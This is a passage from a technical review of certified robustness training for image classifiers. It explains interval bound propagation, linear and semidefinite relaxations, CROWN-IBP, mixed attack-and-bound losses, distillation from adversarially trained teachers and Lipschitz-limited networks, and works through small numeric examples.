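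Suppose a trainer compares weights A, with a worst-case loss of 1, and weights B, with a worst-case loss of 0.5. If an attack finds a loss of 0.5 on B but only 0.3 on A, the trainer wrongly picks A. An upper bound of 1.1 for A and 1.5 for B leads to the same mistake, but the trainer then knows that no permitted input can push the loss above 1.1.

Raghunathan and colleagues describe how the first kind of error arises with the single-step attack. Training against this attack flattens the loss at the training images, and the network can achieve this by making the loss curve sharply just beside them. The gradient at an image is then a poor guide to the loss elsewhere in the perturbation set. A long PGD attack is harder to evade but can still miss changes that cause an error. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues,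 2018) shows a handwritten eight that a network still classified correctly after 200 PGD steps from each of ten random starts. Exhaustive search then found a permitted change that made the network classify it as a two.

Minimising a certified upper bound guarantees only that the worst-case loss is no higher than the value training reaches, which may be poor. Some supporters overstate this guarantee. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) states that minimising an upper bound "guarantees to minimize the robust loss". But a ten-class network whose weights are all zero gives every class the same score on every input. Its certified bound exactly equals its worst-case loss, log 10 ≈ 2.303, yet the network is useless. An optimiser that avoids loose bounds can drift towards such networks, so much of the work on certified training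 aims to prevent this.

### From margins to the loss

Training needs an upper bound on the loss, but relaxations give lower bounds on the margins. In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2017) proved that the margin bounds give an upper bound on the loss if the loss meets two conditions. It must not fall when a wrong class's score rises, and it must not change when every score shifts by the same amount.

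The proof uses the second condition first. Subtract the correct class's score from all the scores, which leaves the loss unchanged. The correct class now has a score of zero, and each wrong class has a score equal to minus its margin. Next, replace each margin with its lower limit. This raises the wrong classes' scores or leaves them alone, so by the first condition the loss cannot fall. For the usual classification loss, with lower limits m₁, m₂ and so on, the result is

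worst-case loss ≤ log(1 + e^(−m₁) + e^(−m₂) + …).

With three classes and limits of 1 and 0.5, the worst-case loss is at most 0.680. As with linear classifiers, it may be lower even if both limits are exact. This kind of bound does not work for squared error on the raw scores, because that loss changes when all the scores shift together. It does work for the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, so the limits used in training can also certify the finished network without a separate verifier.

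### Interval bound propagation

IBP describes what can reach each layer by a centre μ and a radius r for every unit. For the input, the centre is the original image and the radius is ε in every coordinate. A linear layer with weights W and constants b gives

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r,

where |W| is W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The second formula is the exact solution for a linear classifier, applied to each unit separately. The unit's limits are l = μ′ − r′ and u = μ′ + r′. A ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so IBP applies it to both ends and gets the interval from max(0, l) to max(0, u). The next linear layer starts from the centre and radius of that interval.

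In the small network, the margin is 2 − ReLU(x) − 3 ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1.

| | Centre | Radius | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input x | 0 | 1 | −1 to 1 |
| x and −x, before the ReLUs | 0 each | 1 each | −1 to 1 each |
| After the ReLUs | 0.5 each | 0.5 each | 0 to 1 each |
| Margin | 2 − 0.5 − 1.5 = 0 | 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 | −2 to 2 |

The true range of the margin is −1 to 2. Every interval before the last row is exact for its own unit, so all of the error arises in the last layer.

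Gowal and colleagues avoid one source of error by merging the last layer with the subtraction that produces the margins. Suppose a hidden unit h lies between 0 and 1, the correct class scores 2h and a wrong class scores h. Bounding the two scores separately allows a margin as low as 0 − 1 = −1. The merged margin is 2h − h = h, which cannot fall below 0.

All of this takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. On a small MNIST network, Gowal and colleagues needed 3.5 seconds per epoch, compared with 8.5 seconds for adversarial training with seven PGD steps.

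Bounds of this kind had a poor reputation. Wong and Kolter computed ranges layer by layer for a randomly initialised network with four hidden layers. One of the network's scores could vary only between 1.81 and 1.85, but the computed range was −11.68 to 13.47. They called such bounds "essentially vacuous" and developed a tighter relaxation instead.

### Linear relaxations

Wong and Kolter's relaxation keeps track of how each unit depends on the input. If a ReLU's input a is certain to be positive or certain to be negative, the unit is already linear and needs no approximation. If a can lie on either side of zero, between l and u, they enclose the ReLU between straight lines:

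αa ≤ ReLU(a) ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l), with α anywhere from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the two endpoints of the ReLU's graph over the interval. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope from 0 to 1 keeps it on or below the graph.

To bound a margin from below, we work backwards from the output, replacing each unit that raises the margin with its lower line and each unit that lowers it with its upper line. This gives a lower bound that is linear in the previous layer. Repeating the step at every layer gives a linear function of the input, which we can minimize with the exact formula for linear classifiers.

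In the small network both ReLUs lower the margin, and both have limits of −1 and 1, so their upper lines are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2. Substituting them gives

z ≥ 2 − (x + 1)/2 − 3(1 − x)/2 = x.

The lowest value of x is −1, which is the true minimum margin, whereas IBP gave −2. The bound is far too low in the middle of the interval (0 at x = 0, where the margin is 2), but it is exact at both ends, and this margin is lowest at one of them. The bound is rarely exact for deeper networks, because errors in the early layers widen the limits used to construct the lines in later layers.

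Computing the best bound from these lines requires solving a linear program with a variable for every unit, which is too slow to repeat for each image and class. Wong and Kolter instead used the dual problem, a companion maximisation in which every permitted solution gives a valid lower bound on the margin, even if it isn't optimal. They showed that the dual has the form of a network run backwards, almost identical to backpropagation, so a single backward pass gives a bound.

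That pass fixes the lower slope at α = u/(u − l). *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) generalised the method to CROWN, which chooses the lines separately for each unit. For ReLUs, CROWN sets α to 1 if u is larger than |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the relaxation error.

The choice of slope can determine whether a linear relaxation gives a looser bound than IBP. If the small network's first unit raised the margin instead of lowering it, the margin would be 2 + ReLU(x) − 3 ReLU(−x), and its minimum would still be −1. Wong and Kolter's slope of ½ gives a lower bound of −1.5, while CROWN's slope of 0 gives −1. IBP also gives −1, because the interval for the first unit has 0 as its lower end.

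### A semidefinite relaxation

Raghunathan and colleagues used a different method for networks with one hidden layer. If the absolute values of a margin's slopes with respect to the input coordinates never add up to more than G within the perturbation set, the adversary can lower that margin by at most εG. These slopes depend on the input only through which hidden units are on. They let each hidden unit's slope take any value from 0 to 1, even in combinations that no input produces, and looked for the largest G that could result.

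That problem closely resembles MaxCut, the NP-hard splitting problem from the hardness results, and a well-known relaxation of MaxCut works here too. The unknowns are a vector y with entries between −1 and 1. The quantity to maximise depends only on products of pairs of entries, which form the matrix yyᵀ. The relaxation replaces yyᵀ with any positive semidefinite matrix P (one for which vᵀPv is never negative) whose diagonal entries are at most 1. This allows more choices, so the maximum cannot fall, and it makes the problem convex and therefore solvable.

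In the small network, the steepest slope any combination can produce is 3, so the margin cannot fall below 2 − 3 = −1. This bound is also exact.

The semidefinite program depends on the weights but not on the image, so one solution per pair of classes covers every input. Raghunathan and colleagues also used the dual during training and learned the dual variables alongside the weights, so each update needs only the largest eigenvalues of a few matrices. Their method worked only for networks with one hidden layer, whereas Wong and Kolter's applied to deeper networks.

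### CROWN-IBP

The lines in a linear relaxation depend on lower and upper limits, l and u, for every hidden unit. Wong and Kolter computed these limits by running the whole backward calculation for each layer in turn, as if it were the last. They described this step as the part of their approach that scales worst. Training their MNIST network took about five hours, between a hundred and a thousand times as long as ordinary training.

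Zhang and colleagues avoided most of the computation that full CROWN needs with CROWN-IBP, which bounds the hidden units with a forward pass of IBP and then bounds the margins with a single backward pass of CROWN. The backward pass carries one linear function per margin, so with ten classes it takes roughly as much computation as ten forward passes. Full CROWN carries one linear function for every unit in every hidden layer. Kaulen and colleagues note that later work reduced the computation further by bounding the loss directly instead of each margin.

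CROWN-IBP training uses a weighted average of the two lower limits on each margin,

(1 − β) × IBP limit + β × CROWN-IBP limit.

The average of two valid lower limits is also a valid lower limit, so the loss computed from it is still an upper bound on the worst-case loss. In the small network, IBP's limits for the hidden units are exact, so CROWN-IBP gives a lower limit of −1, and the average with β = 0.5 is −1.5.

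### What each bound does to the weights

To see how the bounds affect training, suppose the margin is again 2 − w₁ ReLU(x) − w₂ ReLU(−x), with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 3, so only w₂ needs correcting.

| | Lowest margin | Loss | Loss gradient for w₁ | Loss gradient for w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack from 0.1, ending at x = 1 | 1 | 0.313 | 0.269 | 0 |
| True worst case, x = −1 | −1 | 1.313 | 0 | 0.731 |
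| Linear relaxation | −1 | 1.313 | 0 | 0.731 |
| IBP | −2 | 2.127 | 0.881 | 0.881 |

The linear relaxation gives the same gradient as the true worst case. IBP's bound is 2 − w₁ − w₂ when both weights are positive, so its loss penalizes their sum. Training on it fixes the real weakness but also shrinks w₁, which does no harm at the worst point.

With a learning rate of 1, one update on the IBP loss lowers w₁ to 0.119 and w₂ to 2.119, and the worst-case loss falls from 1.313 to 0.754. A second update lowers the weights to −0.440 and 1.560. The network is now robust, with a lowest margin of 0.440, which IBP computes exactly. Once w₁ is negative, the first unit no longer lowers the margin, so the impossible combination that made the bound loose has no effect.

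Gowal and colleagues reported the same effect on a larger scale. They trained a small network on points in a plane and compared its interval bounds with its actual range of outputs, which they found by dense sampling. The bounds started very loose and tightened during training. They argued that IBP's weakness on arbitrary networks matters little, because training produces a network on which IBP works well.

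The drawback in the example is the change to w₁. The network already classified x = 1 correctly, with a margin of 1, and training with IBP changed w₁ only because the IBP bound is imprecise. In a real network, such unnecessary changes can reduce standard accuracy.

### Making the bounds trainable

Training on IBP at the full ε from the first update usually fails. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, traced part of the problem to the initial weights. With random weights centred on zero, a linear layer with n inputs followed by ReLUs multiplies the average width of the intervals by

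(n/2) × the average of |W|.

The factor of one half arises because a ReLU cuts off, on average, half of each interval. Ordinary initialisation keeps signal sizes stable because positive and negative weights cancel, but |W| has no negative entries, so nothing cancels. Under Xavier initialisation, a common default, the multiplier is √n/4, or about 45 for a layer with 32,768 inputs. A few such layers make certified losses enormous at the start of training.

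The standard remedy is to start with ε at or near zero and raise it gradually. The intervals have no width at ε = 0, so the certified loss equals the ordinary loss and the network can learn to classify before it has to be robust. Wong and Kolter found that some random initialisations never converged on MNIST at ε = 0.1, but all of them converged when training began at 0.05 and ε rose over the first half of the schedule. Gowal and colleagues found the gradual increase necessary for IBP. They also sometimes trained with a larger ε than they tested with, because those networks generalised better.

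Gowal and colleagues added a second schedule, which shifts weight from the clean loss (the loss on the original image) to the certified loss:

κ × clean loss + (1 − κ) × certified loss.

Training began with κ, the weight on the clean loss, at 1 and slowly lowered it to ½. This weakens the argument for upper bounds, because a mixture of the clean loss and the certified bound may be lower than the worst-case loss. In the small network before any update, κ = ½ gives (0.127 + 2.127)/2 = 1.127, below the true 1.313. But since the clean loss is never negative, the worst-case loss is still at most the mixture divided by 1 − κ, or twice the mixture when κ is ½.

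CROWN-IBP has a third schedule, for β. Zhang and colleagues usually started with β = 1, so that the tighter bounds stabilized early training, and reduced it to 0 by the time ε reached its maximum. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, they kept β at 1 throughout. In their tests, IBP without clean loss failed to converge on some networks when the schedule for ε was short, whereas CROWN-IBP trained more reliably.

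These schedules were long. One version of CROWN-IBP used 2,000 passes over CIFAR-10, and ε was still growing during 900 of them. Shi and colleagues tried to shorten the schedules by drawing the initial weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n, which makes the multiplier exactly 1.

Shi and colleagues also found that IBP tends to switch units off permanently. A unit whose input stays negative across the perturbation set always outputs zero, so its interval has no width and adds nothing to the bound, but the unit also contributes nothing to classification. They therefore put batch normalisation after every layer, which re-centres the intervals around zero, and added two temporary penalties while ε was growing. One penalises a layer's intervals for becoming too wide compared with those at the input, and the other penalises very unequal influence on a layer between permanently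 active and permanently inactive units.

With these changes, 160 passes over CIFAR-10 were enough at ε = 8/255, and total training time fell to about a twentieth of the 2,000-pass version's. Over 160 passes, full batch normalisation raised certified accuracy from 30.57 to 32.99 per cent. Adding the new initialisation alone lowered it slightly, to 32.37 per cent, so the initialisation was not the main cause of the improvement. Adding the penalties as well raised it to 34.42 per cent. Shi and colleagues suggest that the smaller initial weights weaken the network's signals early on, when ε is small and the process is still close to ordinary training.

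Kaulen and colleagues later tuned all the settings together and concluded that gradually phasing out the clean loss had been a mistake for both IBP and CROWN-IBP. The best final value of β also depended on the perturbation set. On CIFAR-10, it was high at ε = 2/255 and close to zero at 8/255.

### Cheap proofs and lower accuracy

The main practical claim for certified training is that the finished network is easy to verify. Gowal and colleagues checked their IBP-trained networks with an exact solver, allowing ten minutes per image. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, IBP alone certified 91.79 per cent of test images, and the solver raised this only to 91.95 per cent. The difference was larger on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, where the figures were 44.12 and 50.02 per cent, so a fast proof method can still fail to certify many robust images.

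Raghunathan and colleagues compare this with ordinary software. No program can decide whether an arbitrary piece of code is correct, but programmers can write code that is easy to verify. Similarly, training can be designed to produce networks that are easy to verify, avoiding the hard cases. This answers the hardness results well, provided that some of these networks also classify well.

A network trained with one bound is often hard to certify with another. Raghunathan and colleagues' semidefinite bound certified 65 per cent of MNIST test digits at ε = 0.1 on a network trained with it, while Wong and Kolter's bound certified 1 per cent on the same network. On a network trained with Wong and Kolter's bound, the semidefinite bound certified 7 per cent and Wong and Kolter's certified 74 per cent. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in an IBP-trained MNIST network at ε = 0.3, where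 IBP certified 89.32 per cent of images and CROWN certified 34.74 per cent. A proof by any of these methods is valid, so a low figure from one method is weak evidence about the robustness of a network trained with another.

Proofs that take little compute are also useful after deployment, when nobody knows the correct label. Wong and Kolter suggest computing the bound for whichever class the network predicts. If all the limits are positive, every input within ε receives the same prediction, so no alteration within ε can have turned a correct prediction into a wrong one. The test catches every such alteration, but it also flags some harmless inputs. It offers no protection against changes outside the perturbation set, such as the specially made glasses Wong and Kolter mention, which fooled a face recognition system.

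Supporters concede that standard accuracy falls, sometimes severely. On a reduced-size version of ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes, Gowal and colleagues' certified network classified 15.96 per cent of unaltered images correctly, against 51.16 per cent for an ordinary network of the same design. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, acknowledge the same loss of accuracy in methods that train purely on upper bounds. They report that the leading methods now combine IBP with adversarial training, and so no longer minimise a true upper bound on the worst-case loss.

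## The case for mixing the two and proving robustness afterwards

The combined methods can give up the upper bound because a verifier supplies the proof after training. The training loss only has to lead to weights that classify well and that the verifier can handle. If the loss is too low on some image, the verifier may fail to certify that image, which lowers certified accuracy but cannot produce a false proof. *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) is describing only the training loss when it calls a method sound for minimising a true upper bound, or unsound for using a more precise estimate that may fall below the worst-case loss.

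The approach depends on strong verifiers, because weaker ones can fail to certify images on which the network is robust. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) reports results for a CIFAR-10 network trained on a combination of attacks and IBP bounds. At ε = 2/255, IBP certified none of the test images, the better of the IBP and CROWN bounds certified 52.37 per cent, and branch and bound certified 63.78 per cent.

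### The first combinations

*Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses* (Balunovic and Vechev, 2020) introduced COLT (convex layerwise adversarial training), in which an adversary searches inside a verifier's relaxation for points that would make the proof fail. The first stage is adversarial training on the images themselves. In each later stage, the trainer freezes some of the early layers and computes a zonotope, a region that contains everything those layers can output. Unlike a box, a zonotope captures some of the dependence between units. The attack may then feed the remaining layers any point in that region, and the trainer adjusts those layers to withstand it.

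Some of these points don't correspond to any real input, but training against them still helps because a verifier using the same relaxation cannot rule them out.

COLT is awkward to use because each stage needs its own perturbation size and penalty weight. *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2022) replaces the stages with a single objective, IBP-R. It runs the attack over a region at least 1.6 times as wide as the perturbation set, so that the network learns to be robust with a margin. It also penalises each undecided ReLU by the area of the triangle that many verifiers use to enclose it. For a unit whose input ranges from l to u, the triangle has corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), and its area is |l|u/2. Each unit in the small network has l = −1 and u = 1, so its area is ½. Once a unit is certain to be on or off,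 its penalty is zero and the verifier has one fewer unit to split. IBP-R drops the penalty for any image on which the attack succeeds, because the network probably can't be proved robust on that image.

Fan and Li (2020), in *Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness*, treated the attack loss and the certified bound as two objectives to lower together. Gowal and colleagues had averaged the certified bound with the clean loss, but Fan and Li thought the clean loss was too loose a lower bound on the worst-case loss to guide training towards robustness. Their method, AdvIBP, computes a gradient for each objective. When the two gradients point in broadly similar directions, it moves along the line that bisects the angle between them. When they conflict, it gives one objective priority and lowers it in a direction that leaves the other unchanged. It mostly gives priority to the attack loss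 early in training, when the IBP bound is loose, and to the certified bound later.

Fan and Li found that AdvIBP left 9.1 to 31.9 per cent fewer images uncertified by IBP than training with fixed weights on the two losses did. But De Palma and colleagues later did better than AdvIBP using fixed weights that they tuned, along with Shi and colleagues' initialisation and penalties, so AdvIBP's elaborate balancing of the losses seems to have been unnecessary.

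### Smaller boxes and shorter paths

SABR (small adversarial bounding regions), the method of Müller and colleagues, uses IBP to bound the loss over only a small part of the perturbation set. This part is a box of half-width λε around the input that PGD finds, shifted inwards if it would extend outside the set. Setting λ to 0 gives adversarial training, and setting it to 1 gives IBP training.

Shrinking the box reduces IBP's error more than proportionally. Müller and colleagues observed that in trained networks more ReLU inputs lie below zero than above it. They proved that, under such an imbalance, halving the width of the intervals entering a ReLU layer more than halves the average width of those leaving it. They also used IBP limits to measure the share of undecided ReLUs on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, and found 1.18 per cent in a network trained with IBP, 3.67 per cent with SABR and 65.5 per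 cent with PGD. These shares largely explain why branch and bound works on SABR networks but rarely on PGD ones.

In the small network, take λ = ½. If the attack ends at x = 1, the box runs from 0 to 1. The second unit is off throughout the box, so IBP gives a lowest margin of 1 and a loss of 0.313, the same as the attack alone. If the attack ends at x = −1, the box runs from −1 to 0 and the loss is 1.313, the true worst case. The smaller box removes all of IBP's error, but the loss still depends on where the attack ends. If it ends at x = 1, λ would have to reach 5/6 for the SABR loss to equal the true worst case.

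TAPS divides the network instead of the perturbation set. IBP carries the whole perturbation set through the first part of the network, and PGD then searches the resulting box for the input to the second part that gives the highest loss. The box is too large and PGD may miss its worst point, but Mao and colleagues count on these two errors to offset each other.

Unlike COLT, TAPS trains both parts at once, so training depends on how the attack point would move if the box changed. This movement isn't well defined, so Mao and colleagues use an artificial rule. In each coordinate, an attack point on one of the box's limits moves fully with that limit. The limit's influence declines as the point gets further from it, reaching zero at the middle of the box.

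TAPS also runs a separate attack on each margin, because the input with the highest loss is not always a misclassified one. Suppose there are three classes and two candidate points. The first has margins of 0.1 and 0.1, and the second has margins of −0.1 and 5. The network classifies the first correctly and the second incorrectly, but the first has the higher loss, 1.033 against 0.748. An attack that only maximized the loss would choose the first point and miss the misclassified one.

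The errors in TAPS need not cancel for any particular image. Suppose the first part of a small network computes a = x and b = −x. IBP gives each a range from −1 to 1 and loses the link between them. The attack looks for the lowest value of 2 − ReLU(a) − 3 ReLU(b), changing a and b independently. A ReLU has zero slope when its input is negative, so the attack cannot make progress on that input. From a random start, it is equally likely to end with a margin of 2, 1, −1 or −2, and the true minimum is −1. Mao and colleagues multiply the TAPS loss by the ordinary IBP loss in training to keep the network certifiable.

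### One parameter between the attack and the bound

De Palma and colleagues suspected that these methods worked for a simpler reason than their designers thought. They defined a family of losses with one parameter, α, between 0 and 1. The loss must equal the attack loss at α = 0 and the certified bound at α = 1. As α rises, the loss must change continuously and never fall, so it always lies between the two. They call such a loss "expressive", though "mixed loss" is a plainer name. SABR meets the definition, with λ as α.

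They hypothesized that good results come from being able to tune α, and that the particular formula matters much less. To test this, they chose three very simple formulas. In these formulas, zᵢ are the margins at the input the attack found, and mᵢ are the lower bounds that IBP gives on the margins over the whole perturbation set.

CC-IBP (for "convex combination") mixes the margins and then computes the loss from

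(1 − α)zᵢ + αmᵢ.

MTL-IBP (for "multi-task learning") computes the two losses first and mixes those:

(1 − α) × attack loss + α × certified bound.

Exp-IBP mixes the logarithms of the losses, which puts α in the exponents:

(attack loss)^(1 − α) × (certified bound)^α.

At the same α, MTL-IBP is never below CC-IBP if the loss is a convex function of the margins, as the usual classification loss is. A function L is convex when, for any two points p and q,

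L((1 − α)p + αq) ≤ (1 − α)L(p) + αL(q).

On a graph, this means that a straight line between two points on the curve never passes below it. If p is the list of margins at the attack's input and q is the list of IBP limits, the left side is CC-IBP and the right side is MTL-IBP. Exp-IBP is never above MTL-IBP either, because a weighted geometric mean cannot exceed the arithmetic mean with the same weights.

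The losses from CC-IBP and MTL-IBP can differ greatly when the attack leaves a large margin. Suppose there is only one margin, which is 10 at the attack's input, IBP's lower bound on it is −2, and α is 0.01. CC-IBP uses a margin of 9.88 and gives a loss of about 0.00005, so the loose bound has almost no effect. MTL-IBP gives a loss of 0.021, about 400 times as much, and nearly all of it comes from the bound. This is why MTL-IBP often needs a smaller α to produce a similar network.

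### What a mixed loss leaves unproved

In the small network, the attack that starts at 0.1 finds a margin of 1, and IBP gives a lower bound of −2. At α = 0.5, CC-IBP computes the loss from a margin of −0.5. The table also shows the result if the attack had found the true worst input, where the loss is 1.313.

| Loss at α = 0.5 | Attack ends at x = 1 | Attack ends at x = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack alone | 0.313 | 1.313 |
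| Exp-IBP | 0.816 | 1.671 |
| CC-IBP | 0.974 | 1.701 |
| MTL-IBP | 1.220 | 1.720 |
| IBP alone | 2.127 | 2.127 |

All three mixtures are below the true worst-case loss after the wrong attack and above it after the right one. A trainer can't tell from a mixture's value alone which has happened.

Some α always makes a mixed loss equal the true worst-case loss, because the mixed loss is at or below the true value at α = 0 and at or above it at α = 1. For CC-IBP after the wrong attack, that α is 2/3. But finding the correct α requires knowing the true maximum, and the correct α varies between images and between updates. With the two weights adjustable, one CC-IBP update at α = 0.5 and a learning rate of 1 moves the correct α from 0.67 to 0.86.

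In the same update, the bound supplies a gradient for w₂, the weight that needs correcting, which the attack alone did not. CC-IBP's gradient is 0.622 for w₁ and 0.311 for w₂, so the update lowers w₂ to 2.689 and the worst-case loss from 1.313 to 1.096. An MTL-IBP update lowers the loss to 1.012, and pure IBP lowered it to 0.754. Both mixtures therefore correct a weakness that the attack missed, though more slowly than IBP does. SABR with λ = ½ would not correct it at all after the wrong attack, because its box leaves out the side where the weakness lies.

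A low mixed loss therefore does not certify robustness. Dividing the MTL-IBP loss by α does give an upper bound on the worst-case loss, for the same reason as with Gowal and colleagues' mixture with the clean loss. But De Palma and colleagues set α to 0.004 for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, so the bound is 250 times the mixed loss. A fairly low training loss of 0.5 would guarantee only that the worst-case loss is at most 125.

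In that setting they also attacked over a radius of 4.2/255 but computed the IBP bounds at 2/255. The attack can then end outside the perturbation set, so even the lower end of the mixture is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

The attack matters in practice as well as in theory. When De Palma and colleagues replaced the attacked image in CC-IBP with the original one, and raised α to compensate, certified accuracy at ε = 2/255 fell from 63.78 to 38.80 per cent. A single-step attack did nearly as well as eight PGD steps, reaching 62.94 per cent. At ε = 8/255, where α was much larger, removing the attack lowered certified accuracy only from 35.27 to 33.21 per cent.

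### How accuracy changes with α

De Palma and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks at many values of α and tested each on the first 1,000 test images. Standard accuracy fell steadily as α rose. The share of images that IBP could certify generally rose, except with MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP at ε = 8/255. Empirical robust accuracy and the accuracy certified by branch and bound changed less regularly, and in some settings they rose and then fell.

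The rise and fall has a plausible explanation. When α is near zero, the network may be robust, but the verifier cannot prove it in the time allowed. Increasing α makes proofs easier, but eventually training for tighter bounds makes the network misclassify more images, and a misclassified image can never count as certified. Müller and colleagues had seen the same pattern when they varied the size of SABR's box. At λ = 1, stronger verifiers certified hardly more images than IBP did. As the box shrank, certified accuracy under IBP soon dropped, while certified accuracy under branch and bound rose before it fell.

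The best α therefore depends on the verifier and on ε. At ε = 8/255, it was about 0.5 for all three formulas. At ε = 2/255, where branch and bound is more effective, it was about 0.01 for CC-IBP and between 0.001 and 0.01 for MTL-IBP. Exp-IBP worked well only with α very close to 0.1.

The best α might be the one that brings the mixed loss closest to the true worst-case loss. Mao and colleagues had argued for precision on these grounds. On their small network, SABR's average error was a sixth of IBP's and TAPS's was a fifth of SABR's, and accuracy improved in the same order. De Palma and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10 images held out from training. They estimated the worst-case loss by running branch and bound for 15 seconds on each margin of 100 images, then chose the α with the lowest sum of standard loss and estimated worst-case loss.

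The closest match was usually not the best choice. For CC-IBP at ε = 2/255, α = 0.003 gave the smallest average error and α = 0.01 the lowest sum. On the test set, the network trained with α = 0.003 had 81.93 per cent standard accuracy and 61.12 per cent certified accuracy, while the one trained with α = 0.01 had 79.95 and 63.70 per cent. The accuracy sums differ by only 0.6 points, and someone who cared more about standard accuracy would prefer α = 0.003. Still, these results don't suggest that a trainer should aim for the true value. At ε = 8/255, the better losses were below the branch-and-bound estimate, but that estimate is an upper bound, so these losses may have been above or below the true loss.

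SABR's designers had attributed its success to the small box containing the worst input. De Palma and colleagues tested this explanation by running SABR with the wider attack region, so that at ε = 2/255 the box could lie well outside the perturbation set. This version had slightly better standard and certified accuracy than the original. On TinyImageNet, retuning SABR, mainly with a much smaller box and a stronger penalty on large weights, raised its certified accuracy from 20.46 to 25.85 per cent, close to that of the three simple formulas. This is good evidence that tuning had accounted for much of the apparent difference between methods, but weaker evidence for the definition, because De Palma and colleagues tuned on the evaluation images in their main comparisons, as is common in the field.

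### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Mixed losses still produce networks with lower standard accuracy than adversarial training does. Two methods from 2026 were designed to recover some of the lost accuracy by distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. In both methods, the teacher has the same architecture as the student and was trained with ordinary adversarial training. One of these teachers was the CIFAR-10 network mentioned earlier, which resisted attacks but had a certified accuracy of only 1.2 per cent.

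De Palma's method, CC-Dist, has the student imitate the teacher's features, the values that enter the last layer. Ideally, the student's features would stay close to the teacher's whatever the adversary did. With h for the student's features and t for the teacher's, this means keeping down

max over x′ in S(x) of ‖h(x′) − t(x)‖²,

the largest squared distance between the student's features on any permitted input and the teacher's on the original image. This is another maximum that nobody can compute quickly, and De Palma brackets it in the same way as the worst-case loss. The distance at an attack's input is a lower bound. For an upper bound, IBP gives limits for each of the student's features, and the method takes whichever limit is further from the teacher's value, squares the distance and adds up the results.

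The mixture moves both IBP limits towards the attack's value. Suppose one feature has IBP limits of 0 and 1, and its value is 0.6 at the attack's input and 0.2 in the teacher. The attack gives a lower bound of (0.6 − 0.2)² = 0.16, and IBP gives an upper bound of (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. At α = 0.5 the limits become 0.3 and 0.8. The upper limit is further from the teacher's value, so the mixed distance is (0.8 − 0.2)² = 0.36.

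CC-Dist adds this mixed distance, multiplied by a constant, to the CC-IBP loss and uses the same α in both. The last layer is linear, so the mixed margins in CC-IBP follow directly from the mixed features. De Palma adapted the idea to other methods, computing the upper bound over the small box for SABR and using only the attack's lower bound for IBP-R. On CIFAR-10, distillation raised standard accuracy for every method tried at ε = 2/255, but it had no clear benefit for SABR and MTL-IBP at 8/255. The teacher has to be robust, since ordinary teachers gave worse results.

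The second method, AD-CERT, which Melis and colleagues published in June 2026, works on predictions instead of features. The student sees the attacked image and tries to match the probabilities that the teacher gives for the original image. The loss is

(1 − α) × KL(teacher on x, student on x′) + α × IBP loss,

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and positive otherwise. The teacher plays no part in the IBP term.

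Melis and colleagues prove that, for a fixed attacked image, the KL term gives the student the same gradient as adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities in place of the label. With an ordinary label, the loss keeps falling however large the margin gets, whereas the teacher's probabilities set a finite target for the margin. If the teacher gives the correct class 90 per cent and another class 5 per cent, the best margin between them is log(0.90/0.05), or about 2.9. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the loss smoother.

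Training on attacked images is essential here. A student trained only to match the teacher on original images, without any IBP term, had 30.72 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 2/255, compared with the teacher's 72.41 per cent. Training the student on attacked images to match the teacher's predictions on the originals gave 73.62 per cent.

AD-CERT doesn't satisfy the definition of a mixed loss, because its KL term is not a lower bound on any quantity in the original problem. If the teacher in a two-class problem wrongly gives the correct class a probability of 10 per cent, and the student gives it 99 per cent even on the worst input, the KL term is 3.82 while the worst-case loss is only 0.01. Melis and colleagues still found that certified accuracy responded to α much as it does with true mixed losses, first rising and then collapsing as α fell.

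They also ran AD-CERT and CC-Dist with the same teacher, verifier and settings. CC-Dist had higher standard accuracy, while AD-CERT had higher certified accuracy. They infer that following the formal definition closely may not make networks easier to certify. The comparison somewhat favours AD-CERT, because the shared settings were chosen for AD-CERT. CC-Dist's certified accuracy at ε = 2/255 was 59.80 per cent in this test, well below the 64.43 per cent average De Palma reported, and Melis and colleagues accept that further tuning might narrow the gap.

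## The case for changing the model or the threat so that the maximum becomes easy

All the methods so far take an ordinary ReLU network and a fixed perturbation set, then approximate the worst-case loss. Other methods change the problem instead. They limit how steep the network can be, add random noise to its input, or penalize the adversary for the size of the perturbation rather than setting a hard limit on it. The worst case then has a simple bound, or gradient steps can find it.

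### Networks with a limited slope

Suppose a margin m can change by at most L, called a Lipschitz constant, for each unit of distance the input moves. An adversary who moves the input by less than m/L cannot bring the margin down to zero, so the predicted class stays the same. If L is known in advance, certifying an input takes one ordinary pass through the network.

In the small network, the margin 2 − ReLU(x) − 3 ReLU(−x) changes by at most 3 per unit of x, so dividing the margin by 3 gives a certified radius. At x = 0 the margin is 2 and the certified radius is 2/3, which is exact because the margin reaches zero at x = −2/3. At x = 0.5 the margin is 1.5 and the certified radius is 0.5, although the nearest point where the margin reaches zero is about 1.17 away. The certified radius is smaller than the true distance there because it assumes the steepest slope everywhere, even where the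 network is much flatter.

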